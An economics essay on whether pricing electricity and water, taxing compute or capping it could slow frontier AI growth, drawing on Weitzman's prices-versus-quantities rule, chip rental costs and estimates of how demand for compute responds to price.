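# Pricing Water and Electricity to Govern the Growth of AI Compute

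## Using the price of water and power to slow AI growth

Companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) in data centers, buildings full of servers that use electricity day and night and, in many places, consume water for cooling. The spread of data centers has started arguments in host towns about household bills, water supplies and air quality. A government worried about the speed of AI development would normally consider a legal limit on computing power. It could instead, at least in principle, let the prices of electricity and water rise to what they are worth when scarce, and leave AI companies to decide how much to build.

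A regulator could use the price of water and power to slow AI growth without inspecting a lab's code or ruling on which models are dangerous, because utilities already meter both. But the policy might have little effect, since electricity is a minor part of what an AI company spends, and a company that finds power too expensive in one state can build in another.

### Compute, power and heat

"Compute" is the computing power used to train and run AI models. Engineers measure it in chip-hours or in operations, which are single pieces of arithmetic such as a multiplication. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, starts as billions of arbitrary numbers, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts text well. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an overview for the research institute Epoch AI, Ostrovsky (2026) estimates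 that training a recent frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes around 10^26 operations. If everyone on Earth did one operation each second, this would take about 400 million years. Companies use hundreds of thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs) at once, each doing trillions of operations a second.

Epoch AI estimates that the final training run took less than a quarter of the compute that OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai each used for research and development. Experiments, dead ends and unreleased models took the rest. Once a model is trained, it uses more energy each time it responds to a user's request, a process called inference. Ostrovsky puts the energy for a 100-word message to a free chatbot at 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. That is less than a microwave oven uses in ten seconds. Video generation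 and AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as simple text, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics and forecasts.

Chips need power because every operation moves electric charge through circuits, and practically all of that energy ends up as heat. Nvidia's DGX H100, an eight-GPU server, draws about 10 kilowatts in normal operation, compared with roughly one kilowatt for a conventional server, according to *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them*, a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. Operators pack the servers close together, which is cheap and efficient but concentrates the heat, so they have to use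 more electricity to remove it. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that GPUs account for only about 40 percent of the power at a large AI site, with the rest going to other server parts, the network, power equipment and cooling.

In a modern data center, liquid coolant runs through metal plates and carries heat from the servers to a separate stream of water, which releases it outdoors. If the outdoor equipment works by evaporation, the water leaves the local supply. Many power plants also need cooling water, so some of a data center's water use happens miles away at the plant that supplies its electricity.

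### How much power, and how fast it grows

Power, in gigawatts (GW), is the rate at which a site draws electricity, and energy, in terawatt-hours (TWh), is the total it draws over a period such as a year. Epoch AI estimated that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, close to the peak demand of New York State. It multiplied the five largest chip makers' sales by each chip's rated power, then by 2.5 to allow for the building's other power use. The estimate is closer to an upper limit than a measurement because it assumes that every chip runs at full power at the same time.

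The IEA puts electricity use by all the world's data centers, including those that handle email and video, at 485 TWh in 2025. AI running at Epoch AI's ceiling of 30 GW for the whole year would use about 263 TWh, little more than half of the total. AI's true share was probably well below that.

The growth rates are harder to reconcile than the levels. Ostrovsky reports that the power required to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year, as have data center power requirements. Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest single AI site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The IEA's growth figures are lower, and they track electricity consumed, not capacity installed. They show consumption rising in 2025 by 50 percent at AI-focused data centers and by 17 percent at all data centers. In April 2026 the IEA projected that all data centers together would use 950 TWh in 2030,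 around 3 percent of world demand, and that consumption at AI-focused sites would triple in five years, or grow about 25 percent a year. By November its 2030 projection for all data centers, under governments' stated policies, was roughly 1,000 TWh (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026).

Yearly doubling therefore cannot continue for the rest of the decade. Five more doublings from 30 GW would give 960 GW at the end of 2030, which at full load would equal more than a quarter of the IEA's projection of world electricity use. Nobody forecasts that; Ostrovsky's own extrapolation for American AI data centers is 100 GW by the end of the decade. The doubling will slow, and the IEA lists possible causes, including shortages of grid connections, gas turbines and the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Developers already face scarcity, mostly as a wait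 for a grid connection. The proposal to use scarcity prices would, in part, have them pay more instead of waiting.

### What a price, a tax and a cap do

A hypothetical data center that draws a steady 100 megawatts would use 876,000 megawatt-hours a year, which would cost about $44 million at $50 per megawatt-hour.

Suppose the grid operator adopts scarcity pricing, which raises the price when supply runs short, up to the value users place on the last unit. During 50 hours of a hot summer, electricity costs $2,000 per megawatt-hour. If the data center draws 100 megawatts through those hours, it pays $10 million instead of the $250,000 it would have paid without scarcity pricing. If it shuts down, it avoids the whole charge and loses 0.6 percent of its computing for the year. Scarcity pricing does not discourage it from computing during the other 8,710 hours.

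Suppose instead that a legislature taxes data center electricity at $10 per megawatt-hour. The bill rises by nearly $9 million, about as much as in the hot summer, but pausing for 50 hours now avoids almost none of the increase. To cut the tax much, the operator has to use less electricity all year. If the law instead caps the site at 80 megawatts, the operator cannot buy the other 20 at any price. A compute cap similarly limits the operations or chips that a training run, a company or a country may use.

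Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, set out the theory behind the tax. An externality is a harm that an activity does to people who are not party to it. In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou argued that a tax could correct an externality by making those responsible pay for it. In the textbook version, the rate equals the harm that one more unit of the activity does to others. What the tax applies to, called the tax base, matters as much as the rate. Companies can respond by cutting back on whatever is taxed, finding a substitute, or passing the cost to customers, who may then buy less. They can also carry on as before and treat the tax as a fee, which Faivre and Cen regard as a strength as well as a weakness, since a government may want to price a harm without forbidding the activity.

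A government that sets a price knows what each additional unit will cost a company but has to guess how much compute will result. If it sets a cap that it can enforce, it knows the amount of compute but has to guess the cost. The economist Martin Weitzman developed a rule for judging which wrong guess would be more dangerous.

### Local strain and frontier risk

People who want data centers to pay more for power and water may have either of two goals, and people tend to conflate the two in public debate.

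One aim is to make data centers pay for the strain they put on grids, rivers and neighbors. Faivre and Cen give the example of AEP Ohio, a utility whose residential customers could expect their electricity bills to rise by $27 in June 2025, partly because of growing data center demand. In Memphis, nitrogen dioxide spiked in neighborhoods near an xAI data center after the company installed gas turbines there. Growing demand does not always raise prices. Ostrovsky cites a 2025 study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in which states with growing electricity demand tended to have lower average retail prices. The IEA's explanation is that new customers on a grid with spare capacity help pay for existing plants and wires. Any harm is local and often limited to certain hours, and engineers and accountants can make a fair attempt at measuring it. Once a data center has paid the full cost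 of that harm, this aim gives no reason to want it smaller.

The other aim is to restrain frontier AI because of its risks to society. Faivre and Cen list catastrophic risk (loss of control over AI systems, or severe misuse of them) as a separate externality from water and electricity. It would harm people everywhere, including future generations, regardless of how scarce water was where the chips ran. Nobody can confidently calculate the matching tax rate, because nobody knows how likely the harm is. The harm also does not build up unit by unit. Faivre and Cen observe that the damage from electricity demand scales with use, whereas releasing a powerful model without safeguards cannot be undone. They conclude that harms of the second kind call for a price close to the upstream activity.

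A policy can fully cover the cost of local strain without slowing frontier AI. The hypothetical data center that shuts down for 50 hours relieves the grid when it is most strained and still does 99.4 percent of its computing for the year. An even smaller cut may be enough. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that if American data centers cut their yearly consumption by a quarter of one percent, by partly shutting down at peak times, the grid would have room for another 76 GW of demand, though the engineering is difficult. If that estimate is right, good scarcity pricing could speed up the building of AI data centers, because it would give their owners a reason to use less power at peak times, and a crowded grid could then take on more of them.

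Efficiency gains can also serve one of the two aims without the other. Faivre and Cen concede that a tax on power or water "may not reduce the number of data centers", but it can push companies toward methods that need less of either. That would help a town with a strained water system, though it may do nothing for someone worried about frontier models, since a company that gets more computing from each kilowatt-hour can use the gain to train a larger model. Epoch AI estimates that AI hardware becomes about 40 percent more energy-efficient each year. At that pace, a fixed supply of electricity would support more than five times as much compute after five years. Conversely, a strict cap on training runs would do little for a town whose data center mainly answers chatbot requests.

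Arguing from the industry's side, ITIF objects that complaints about AI's total electricity use are a proxy for unease about the scale or pace of AI when the critic can name no concrete harm to bills, reliability or the environment. This is probably true of some critics. But someone who thinks the pace is dangerous could agree and ask whether electricity use is a good enough proxy to target deliberately to slow AI.

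### Who proposes what

Market advocates want water and power prices to reflect scarcity. *The Data Center Water Panic Has a Better Answer*, published in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, argues that most city utilities charge only for pipes and operations, and that data centers should pay them what the water is worth or buy water rights from willing sellers. On electricity, ITIF blames market rules for higher household bills and opposes bans and caps. Neither wants to slow AI, and both expect that better pricing could let it grow without harming data centers' neighbors.

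Supporters of corrective taxes want companies to pay for harms that market prices leave out. Faivre and Cen would set a separate tax for each harm. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a surcharge on the use of AI models, measured in tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), and discuss why a tax on operations might be better. They are concerned about lost tax revenue and falling living standards as AI automates work.

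Advocates of direct limits base their case on the danger of the technology. The best-known early statement, the March 2023 open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Later proposals defined the limit as a number of computing operations.

Few authors have proposed using the price of water or electricity to reduce frontier risk. Writers on that risk who discuss prices have mostly focused on the price of compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, an October 2026 paper, cites one such work, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, on compute pricing and the "safety tax" of its title. The case for resource prices therefore has to draw on work done for other purposes, and it depends on three conditions all being met. The price would have to be high enough to change the plans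 of companies that, as Ostrovsky points out, spend far more on chips than on energy. It would have to reach the sites where frontier training happens, including those that make their own power, as xAI did when it brought a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days with gas turbines. And officials would have to keep the price that high for years, even though wealthy customers would have strong reasons to lobby for a discount.

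## When a price works better than a limit

Suppose two AI companies each plan to use 100 units of compute, and every unit does $10 of harm to outsiders. The first company plans to use 20 of its units on experiments of little value, and would lose only $4 on each of those it gave up. The second would lose $15 on every unit it gave up. Under Pigou's rule, the tax equals the harm, or $10 a unit. The first company would drop its 20 units, and the second would pay the tax and keep using all 100. The cut would cost $80 and prevent $200 of harm. A law limiting each company to 90 units would also remove 20 units, but it would cost $190 because half of them would come from the second company.

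To set this tax, the government has to know the harm but not what compute is worth to either company. Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, describe this as harnessing the firm's own information, and it is the main reason economists traditionally preferred taxes. The example favors the tax, though, because each unit does $10 of harm regardless of the total. If harm per unit rises with the total, it matters how many units the companies use altogether, and a tax lets them decide that number.

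### Weitzman's rule

Weitzman began *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) by pointing out that a regulator who knew everything could use either a price or a limit, because for any limit there is normally a price that produces the same result. The two differ only when the regulator has to guess the right level and cannot change it for a while.

Weitzman treats the regulated good as something desirable, such as clean air. Here that good is a reduction in compute. The benefit of each unit of reduction is the harm it prevents, and the cost is the value a company loses by giving up that compute. The benefit of one more unit usually falls as reductions increase, and the slope of that line is B'', a negative number. The cost of one more unit rises because companies give up their least valuable computing first, and the slope of that line is C''. The regulator estimates where the two lines cross. It can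 then order that amount of reduction or charge companies the price at that point for every unit of compute they keep.

Then the regulator turns out to be wrong about costs. Its errors average zero and have a variance of σ². Under a limit, companies make the ordered reduction whatever it costs them. Under a price, they cut until one more unit of reduction would cost more than the charge. If their costs are higher than the regulator expected, they stop early, by the size of the error divided by C''. Stopping early saves them money and lets through some harm. Weitzman's formula averages the net result over all the possible errors:

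Δ = (σ² / 2C''²) × (B'' + C'')

Δ is the expected advantage of the price over the limit. Since B'' is negative, the price works better if the cost line is steeper than the benefit line, and the limit works better if it is less steep. A larger variance increases the size of Δ without changing its sign.

If C'' = 2 and σ² = 4, the regulator's cost estimate might be $2 too low half the time and $2 too high the other half. The regulator expects the two lines to cross at $10 and sets the price there. In the first case, B'' = -0.5, so harm per unit hardly changes. If costs turn out $2 higher than expected, a company facing the $10 price cuts one unit less than planned. That unit would have cost $11 to cut, and leaving it uncut causes $10.25 of harm, so society ends up 75 cents better off than under a limit. If costs turn out $2 lower, the company cuts one unit more than planned, spending $9 to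 prevent $9.75 of harm. The gain is again 75 cents, which matches the formula's 0.5 × 1.5.

In the second case, B'' = -6. The missing unit now saves $11 but allows $13 of harm, and the extra unit costs $9 but prevents only $7 of harm. The price is $2 worse than the limit either way, which matches the formula's result of 0.5 × -4 = -2.

A price can also fail badly when marginal cost is nearly flat, because a small mistake in the charge then changes the quantity a lot. If C'' is 0.2 in the first case, companies miss the target by ten units, and the price goes from being 75 cents better than the limit to $15 worse. Weitzman thought cautious planners would often choose limits for this reason.

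The example treats the whole industry as one company. With several companies whose cost surprises are unrelated, a price does better relative to separate quotas than it would with one company, because whichever company can cut cheaply does more of the cutting and the errors partly cancel. In Weitzman's version of the formula for many producers, price and quotas would tie in the second case with three such companies, and the price would be better with four. But the few companies at the frontier buy similar chips and react to the same discoveries, so their surprises probably coincide. If they always do, the industry behaves like one company and the original rule applies.

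Errors about harm do not appear in the formula because they make a price and a limit worse by the same amount, but this holds only if they are unrelated to errors about cost. Kaplow and Shavell consider this normal, because what a pollutant does to the body has little to do with the price of a filter. The assumption is much weaker for AI, where the same capabilities make a model valuable and dangerous. A breakthrough could increase both the value and the danger, and companies facing a fixed tax would respond by using more compute just as it became more dangerous. In the first case above, if harm per unit were $1 higher whenever costs were $2 higher, and $1 lower whenever they were $2 lower, the price would go from being 75 cents better than the limit to 25 cents worse.

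### Whether AI risk has a threshold

Suppose that training runs are harmless up to a certain size and disastrous beyond it. The last unit of reduction needed to stay below that size prevents the whole disaster, and any further reduction brings no benefit. The benefit line drops almost vertically, so B'' is hugely negative and a limit works much better than a price. A tax that is slightly too low can let a company exceed the dangerous size, while a limit set below that size holds however much compute is worth to the company that year. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Ordering airlines to supply them may waste money, but it is safer than offering a price for flights and hoping that enough planes turn up.

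In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof argues that caps suit misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend) and catastrophic misuse, because these either cause a catastrophe or do not. The post argues that a tax suits job losses, which grow more smoothly with the use of AI.

Even if a catastrophe is all or nothing, its probability can rise gradually with compute, and Weitzman's rule depends on how expected harm changes with each unit of compute. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the risk as a monthly hazard that grows with capability. In its scenario, the most advanced model, without any protection from safety research, carries about 57 times the permitted hazard, which is close to 1 percent a month. The hazard rises steeply over 18 months of development, but without a sudden jump.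 These figures come from one forecasting group's judgments, since nobody has measured the hazard.

AI progress lasts, which gives some support to limits. Karp and Hoel (2001) report that in several studies of pollutants that build up over time, the case for quotas is stronger when the pollutant decays slowly, and training methods do not decay at all.

Even if there is a threshold for disaster, nobody knows where it is. If it lies somewhere in the next 100 steps of training scale, and every step is equally likely to cross it, each step adds 1 percent of the disaster's harm to the expected harm. A constant expected harm per step is the condition that most favors a price. *Climate Change Catastrophes* (Pizer 2003) shows the same effect for global warming. When the location of a sharp threshold is uncertain, with a standard deviation of three degrees, the expected damage curve becomes smooth.

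Pizer's main simulations are less favorable to prices, because they fix the threshold at three degrees of warming and let damage rise steeply beyond it. In the most extreme case, six degrees destroys nearly the whole economy. Even so, the best limit on emissions never beats the best tax by more than 10 percent. One reason is that the threshold is a temperature, and a limit on emissions cannot guarantee a temperature because the climate may be more or less sensitive than expected. A government that wants to be nearly certain of staying below the threshold therefore has to set a very low limit. The other reason is that avoiding catastrophe is worth so much that either policy, if strict enough, achieves most of the gain.

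Both reasons seem to carry over to AI. Compute is a precursor to capability, as carbon dioxide is to warming, and a company with better algorithms can reach a dangerous capability while staying under a compute cap. How strict the policy is also matters more than whether it is a tax or a cap. A tax that correctly priced a serious chance of human extinction would be more than any company could pay, so in practice it would be a ban. A tax that companies can comfortably afford would achieve little of the gain that Pizer describes.

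Pizer's model leaves out one advantage of limits. Regulators may learn where the danger lies by testing each new AI model, and a limit on growth gives them time to do so. The blogger makes this argument for a cap that rises over time. A tax can also slow growth, but companies will pay more for compute as it becomes more useful, so the tax will have less effect over time unless its rate keeps rising.

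### Between a price and a limit

Weitzman compares one fixed price with one fixed quantity, and he concedes that there is no deep reason to consider only those two. Kaplow and Shavell object that a government could instead publish a tax schedule in which the rate rises with the harm, as an income tax rate rises with earnings. In the second case above, the rate would be $10 at the planned level and $6 higher for each unit by which a company fell short of it. A company with unexpectedly high costs would stop a quarter of a unit short, where its cost and the tax rate are both $11.50. The result is 25 cents better than under the limit and $2.25 better than under the fixed price. A hard limit is a crude tax schedule, with a rate of zero up to the limit and an infinite rate beyond it.

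Kaplow and Shavell argue that uncertainty about harm does not make a limit the better choice, because the government can base the tax schedule on expected harm. They acknowledge a difficulty when many companies cause one harm together, because the right rate for each company depends on what the others do, and nobody knows the total until the end of the period. The government can apply the schedule to each training run if the danger from AI depends on the size of a single run, but if it depends on how fast the whole field moves, companies will have to plan without knowing their tax rate.

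A cap with a price ceiling is a simpler way to get much of the same benefit. Roberts and Spence (1976) worked out the theory in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*, and Kaplow and Shavell credit them with proving that a mixture of tax and limit works better than either alone. The government issues a fixed number of permits and promises to sell more at a stated price. The system works as a cap while permits trade below that price and as a tax once they reach it. With a ceiling of $11.50 in the second case, a company with high costs would buy an extra quarter of a permit, the same amount as under the ideal schedule. If the government also bought permits back at $8.50, the system would match the ideal schedule when costs were low.

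How much a hybrid gains depends on how steeply the harm rises. *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited* estimates that the worldwide gain from climate policy is $337 billion with the best tax and $69 billion with the best permit system. The best hybrid does only slightly better than the tax because the harm in that model rises gently.

A price ceiling has a drawback for frontier risk because it releases extra permits when companies want compute most, which may be when a breakthrough has made compute most dangerous. If companies can save permits, those expecting higher prices will also buy as many as they can at the ceiling, so a careful design limits the number of extra permits. The blogger instead proposes a progressive tax on each AI company's research compute up to a hard cap, with a separate cap on any single training run. A company could raise its research cap by showing regulators that it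 could manage faster progress safely.

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes permit trading for compute. Trading brings back the savings of a price only if every unit is equally harmful. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that fixed quotas can beat tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, but a computing operation probably becomes more dangerous when a startup sells the permit for it to a frontier lab.

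### Putting the charge on the harmful act

The argument so far has assumed that the government charges for compute, or at least for something that rises and falls with the danger. Electricity and water use track the danger less closely. A Pigouvian tax applies to the pollutant itself, not to the factory's output (Fullerton 2001). A steelmaker that pays for each ton of smoke has a reason to install a filter, while one that pays for each ton of steel may make less steel but has no reason to make it more cleanly. Economists call taxing the harm directly the targeting principle, and it matters even more for inputs such as electricity and water, which harmless activities also use.

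A kilowatt-hour is the same whether it trains a frontier model or serves video. Suppose one kilowatt-hour in ten does $1 of harm and the other nine do none. The right charge is $1 on the harmful one and nothing on the rest. A uniform charge equal to the average harm would be 10 cents, so the harmful user would pay a tenth of what it should and the nine harmless users would pay for harm they don't cause. If the harmful user also responds less to price than the others, as a rich AI company might, the best uniform charge is even lower, because it would mostly discourage harmless use.

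The economist Brian Albrecht makes a similar complaint about compute in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026). He points out that drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection all use it, and cites a result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees that governments should not tax the inputs of production. That result is about raising revenue efficiently, and it does not rule out a tax meant to correct a harm. Albrecht replies that compute may benefit outsiders enough to deserve a subsidy, although he is skeptical of externality arguments in general. He does not estimate the danger from frontier models, so his case against a corrective tax is incomplete. His point about shared inputs still holds, and it is a stronger objection to a tax on electricity, which almost everyone uses.

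The charge would also apply to work that reduces the danger. In Gan's model, safety research competes with capability research and customers for the same chips. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models developers in a race who divide their compute between performance and safety, and the government cannot set this split by changing the price. Higher power prices might lead a company to cut safety work first, especially if a rival is close behind.

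The best defense of a poorly targeted charge is that officials can collect it. Faivre and Cen note that a tax on the tokens customers buy, like the one Irwin and colleagues propose, would miss the training of new models, while a tax on data center electricity would reach both training and everyday use, including at sites that AI companies own. Utilities already measure electricity continuously, whereas a regulator would need a company's records to count its research compute. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that thresholds based on compute or cost can be poor proxies for risk but may be the only workable ones until governments can evaluate AI systems well. But the paper's strongest example is a duty to register large models, which burdens harmless developers very little. A high electricity price would cost harmless users a great deal, so it needs a better proxy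 for risk than a registration rule does.

A price on water and electricity is much better suited to the strain that data centers put on their neighbors. A kilowatt-hour burdens a crowded grid equally whether it goes to a frontier lab or a video service, so the price should be the same for both. But it has to vary by place and hour, as the harm does. Faivre and Cen observe that a gallon of water does more harm where water is scarce, so a single national rate would be too low in some towns and too high in others. Scarcity pricing handles this better than a flat tax because it rises as supply runs short, which also brings it close to the rising schedule that Kaplow and Shavell recommend. If the price doesn't reduce demand in time, the grid operator can still impose a limit by cutting customers off, since overload is the one part of the problem where harm rises suddenly past a threshold.

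Even a local charge has to apply to whatever causes the harm. A higher price for grid electricity would give a company more reason to run gas turbines like xAI's in Memphis. To protect the people living nearby, the government would have to charge for the turbines' exhaust.

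## How much AI companies would pay for electricity

An AI chip earns more than 30 times what its electricity costs, so an electricity price increase that would close a steel mill may make little difference to a data center.

### What a chip earns from a kilowatt-hour

*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of powering American data centers that train models on Nvidia's H100, a chip introduced in 2022. In the training runs it uses for its measurements, an eight-chip server drew 7.3 kilowatts on average, or 0.91 per chip, and 8.5 at most. (ITIF's figure of 10 kilowatts for such a server is close to its rated maximum.) If cooling and electrical losses add 20 percent, one chip uses about 1.1 kilowatt-hours of electricity per hour. Newkirk and colleagues value an hour of H100 use at $2.40, the going rent when they set up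 their model.

Industrial customers in East Texas and Georgia pay less than 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. At 6 cents, the electricity for a chip-hour costs 6.6 cents, under 3 percent of the rent. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) puts the American industrial average at 7 to 8 cents. At 8 cents, electricity would still cost under 4 percent of the rent.

An owner who already has the chip will keep it running as long as the rent covers the cost of running it. For an H100 that rents for $2.40 an hour, switching off would save money only if power reached about $2.20 per kilowatt-hour, or $2,200 per megawatt-hour. The imaginary data center that faced a price of $2,000 per megawatt-hour for 50 hours of a hot summer would therefore run through the emergency if it were full of these chips, and would earn 20 cents per chip-hour after running costs.

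*Quantifying and Attributing Power Flexibility from GPU-Heavy Data Centers* (Ji, Crozier and Liska, 2026) found a similar result by simulating 400 chips working through 150 jobs over five days, at $2.30 per chip-hour, with a one-hour electricity price spike in the middle. At $30 per megawatt-hour, cooling the system in advance and moving a few small jobs into gaps in the schedule already saved money. The operator began to reorder or delay other jobs slightly at about $600, and did so on a large scale only above $3,000. Pausing a job saved only part of the power because a simulated server without a job still drew 900 of its 3,000 watts.

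Ji and colleagues suggest that a company training its own models might pause at a lower electricity price, because no customer is paying by the hour. Newkirk and colleagues treat the rental price as the minimum value of a chip-hour, since a company that got less than $2.40 of value from one could rent the chip out instead. Their view seems right wherever chips are fully booked, because a company cannot make up an idle hour later.

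Newer chips earn even more from each kilowatt-hour. Epoch AI estimates that GPUs use only about 40 percent of a large site's power, so a chip rated at one kilowatt, such as Nvidia's B200, needs about 2.4 kilowatts at peak. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, cites two firms that track rental prices. In early December 2026, Ornn put the B200 at $8.92 an hour and SemiAnalysis put it at $6.62. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, power is about 2 percent of either rent, and the break-even price is between $2.70 and $3.70 per kilowatt-hour. The H100 has become more expensive too. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that price for actual deals in mid-October and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones. A rent of $2.40 is therefore on the low side and slightly overstates the current importance of electricity.

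Electricity is a larger share of the cost of a chip-hour than of its rent, because the rent includes the owner's profit. 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, says that cloud companies recover the cost of their chips in about nine months. Nine months of rent at $8.92 an hour is roughly $59,000. Spread over five years of continuous use, that is $1.34 an hour, while power costs 15 cents an hour. On those figures, electricity is about 10 percent of the combined cost of chips and power, and somewhat less when the building and staff are included.

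Newkirk and colleagues also call electricity the primary operating cost of a data center. It can still be a small share of the total cost, because hardware is a capital cost and far exceeds every operating cost. Litowitz and colleagues reach a similar result for the United States. They multiply the highest projection of AI electricity use in 2028, 326 terawatt-hours, by 7 cents per kilowatt-hour and get a bill of roughly $23 billion, which they expect to be a small fraction of the industry's revenue.

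### From the price of power to the amount of compute

Data centers buy electricity only because someone wants the computing, which economists call derived demand. A higher power price reduces compute by making a chip-hour more expensive, after which customers decide how many fewer chip-hours to buy. If power is 2.7 percent of the cost, a 10 percent rise in its price makes a chip-hour 0.27 percent more expensive. If the price elasticity of demand for compute is -1, customers then buy 0.27 percent less. In general:

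Change in compute ≈ cost share of power × elasticity of demand for compute × change in the price of power

Doubling the power price therefore cuts compute by less than 3 percent, which an industry that doubles its compute every year makes up in two weeks. The hypothetical tax of $10 per megawatt-hour on the 100-megawatt data center adds about one cent to the cost of a chip-hour and would delay the industry's compute growth by two or three days.

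The rule gives the change in compute, but electricity use can fall by much more, because companies can do the same computing with less power by buying more efficient chips or running their chips more slowly. The standard formula for derived demand adds a second term for this, equal to the non-electricity share of total cost times the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily companies replace one input with others. If that elasticity is 0.3, a 10 percent rise in the power price would cut electricity use by about 3.2 percent and compute by less than 0.3 percent.

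### The tax that would cut compute by a quarter

The same reasoning can start from the goal. Suppose that a government wants 25 percent less compute a year from now than there would otherwise be. If the elasticity, written ε, is the same at every price, the tax per kilowatt-hour is:

Tax = ($2.40 ÷ 1.1) × (0.75^(1/ε) − 1)

If the elasticity is -1, the price of a chip-hour has to rise by a third, or 80 cents. A chip-hour uses 1.1 kilowatt-hours, so this requires a tax of 73 cents per kilowatt-hour.

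| Elasticity of demand for compute | Cut in compute if the power price doubles | Growth lost, if compute doubles yearly | Tax per kWh for a 25 percent cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| -0.5 | 1.3 percent | 1 week | $1.70 |
| -1 | 2.7 percent | 2 weeks | $0.73 |
| -2 | 5.3 percent | 4 weeks | $0.34 |

Even the lowest of these taxes is more than five times the price of the electricity. At 73 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 100-megawatt data center would owe about $640 million a year in tax, on top of a power bill of $44 million. Under the 2028 projection that Litowitz and colleagues use, the tax would raise nearly $180 billion a year even after compute fell by a quarter. A legislature that relied on that money might become reluctant to see compute fall further.

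If compute doubles every year, a 25 percent cut offsets only five months of growth, after which compute would resume doubling from a lower level. To hold growth to 50 percent a year, the government would have to keep raising the tax. At an elasticity of -1, and with rents and efficiency otherwise unchanged, the tax would need to be 73 cents per kilowatt-hour in the first year, $1.70 in the second and $3 in the third. Better chips would require higher taxes, because each kilowatt-hour supports more valuable computing. With the B200, a 25 percent cut would take a tax of between 90 cents and $1.22.

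### How much demand responds to price

These figures depend heavily on the elasticity, and the evidence for any particular value is weak. Litowitz and colleagues argue that each tenfold fall in the cost of running a model expands the market more than tenfold, which implies an elasticity stronger than -1. As an example, they write that demand exploded after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model in January 2025, but they do not measure the increase. Demand for AI was also growing quickly for other reasons, and better models were arriving along with the cheaper ones.

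Evidence from 2026 hints at the opposite. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices plunged during the year and usage surged, but spending on AI slowed sharply. With an elasticity of exactly -1, a price cut leaves spending unchanged. If the price cuts caused the slowdown, as Phillips believes, the elasticity was weaker than -1. Ara Kharazian, the lead economist at the payments company Ramp, told Phillips that the heaviest users were slowing their spending fastest, since a fairly cheap model can now do much of the work.

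This is also a poor measurement for the purpose because a company that switches to a smaller model may buy more tokens and use less compute. The behavior of business customers is also weak evidence about the laboratories that train frontier models. Those laboratories are in a race, and Newkirk and colleagues think that frontier training is probably worth substantially more to them than the rental price. I would guess that the price elasticity of their demand is closer to -0.5 than to -2 over a year or two, which would put the tax needed for a 25 percent cut well above a dollar.

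Rental prices don't show how much compute customers would buy at a higher price, either. The B200's rental price rose in three months by 40 percent on Ornn's index and by 20 percent on SemiAnalysis's, while AI use was also growing. Price and use both rose because customers wanted more compute, so the figures can't isolate how price affects the amount customers buy. Measuring that would require a price change that began on the supply side, such as one caused by a tax in one country or an accident at a chip factory.

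### Who pays while chips are scarce

Each tax in the table rests on the assumptions that data center owners can pass the tax on to customers and that chip makers and builders will supply less compute when customers buy less. Neither assumption holds while chips are scarce.

Suppose there are a million H100s and no more will arrive this year. The rent settles at $2.40 per chip-hour, the price at which customers want exactly a million chips. A tax of 73 cents per kilowatt-hour adds 80 cents to the hourly cost of running each chip, but it changes neither the number of chips nor what customers will pay for them. If owners raised the rent to $3.20, customers would leave some chips idle. The owners of those chips would rather rent them out for less than earn nothing, so competition would bring the rent back to $2.40. After paying for power and tax, owners would keep $1.53 per chip-hour instead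 of $2.33. Every chip would still be running, so the tax, which was supposed to cut compute by a quarter, would not reduce it at all.

Over a longer period, lower profits should discourage owners from buying more chips, by an amount that depends on how profitable the chips are. If a B200 pays for itself in nine months at $8.92 an hour, the same tax would extend that to about eleven months, and few investors would cancel an order over two months. Nvidia, the dominant chip maker, could also absorb part of the loss. Litowitz and colleagues put its gross margin at nearly 75 percent as of 2024. If $1.20 of the $2.40 rent pays for Nvidia's hardware, about 90 cents of that is gross profit, so Nvidia could cut its prices enough to cover the whole 80-cent tax and still recover its production costs. It would rather do that than lose many sales.

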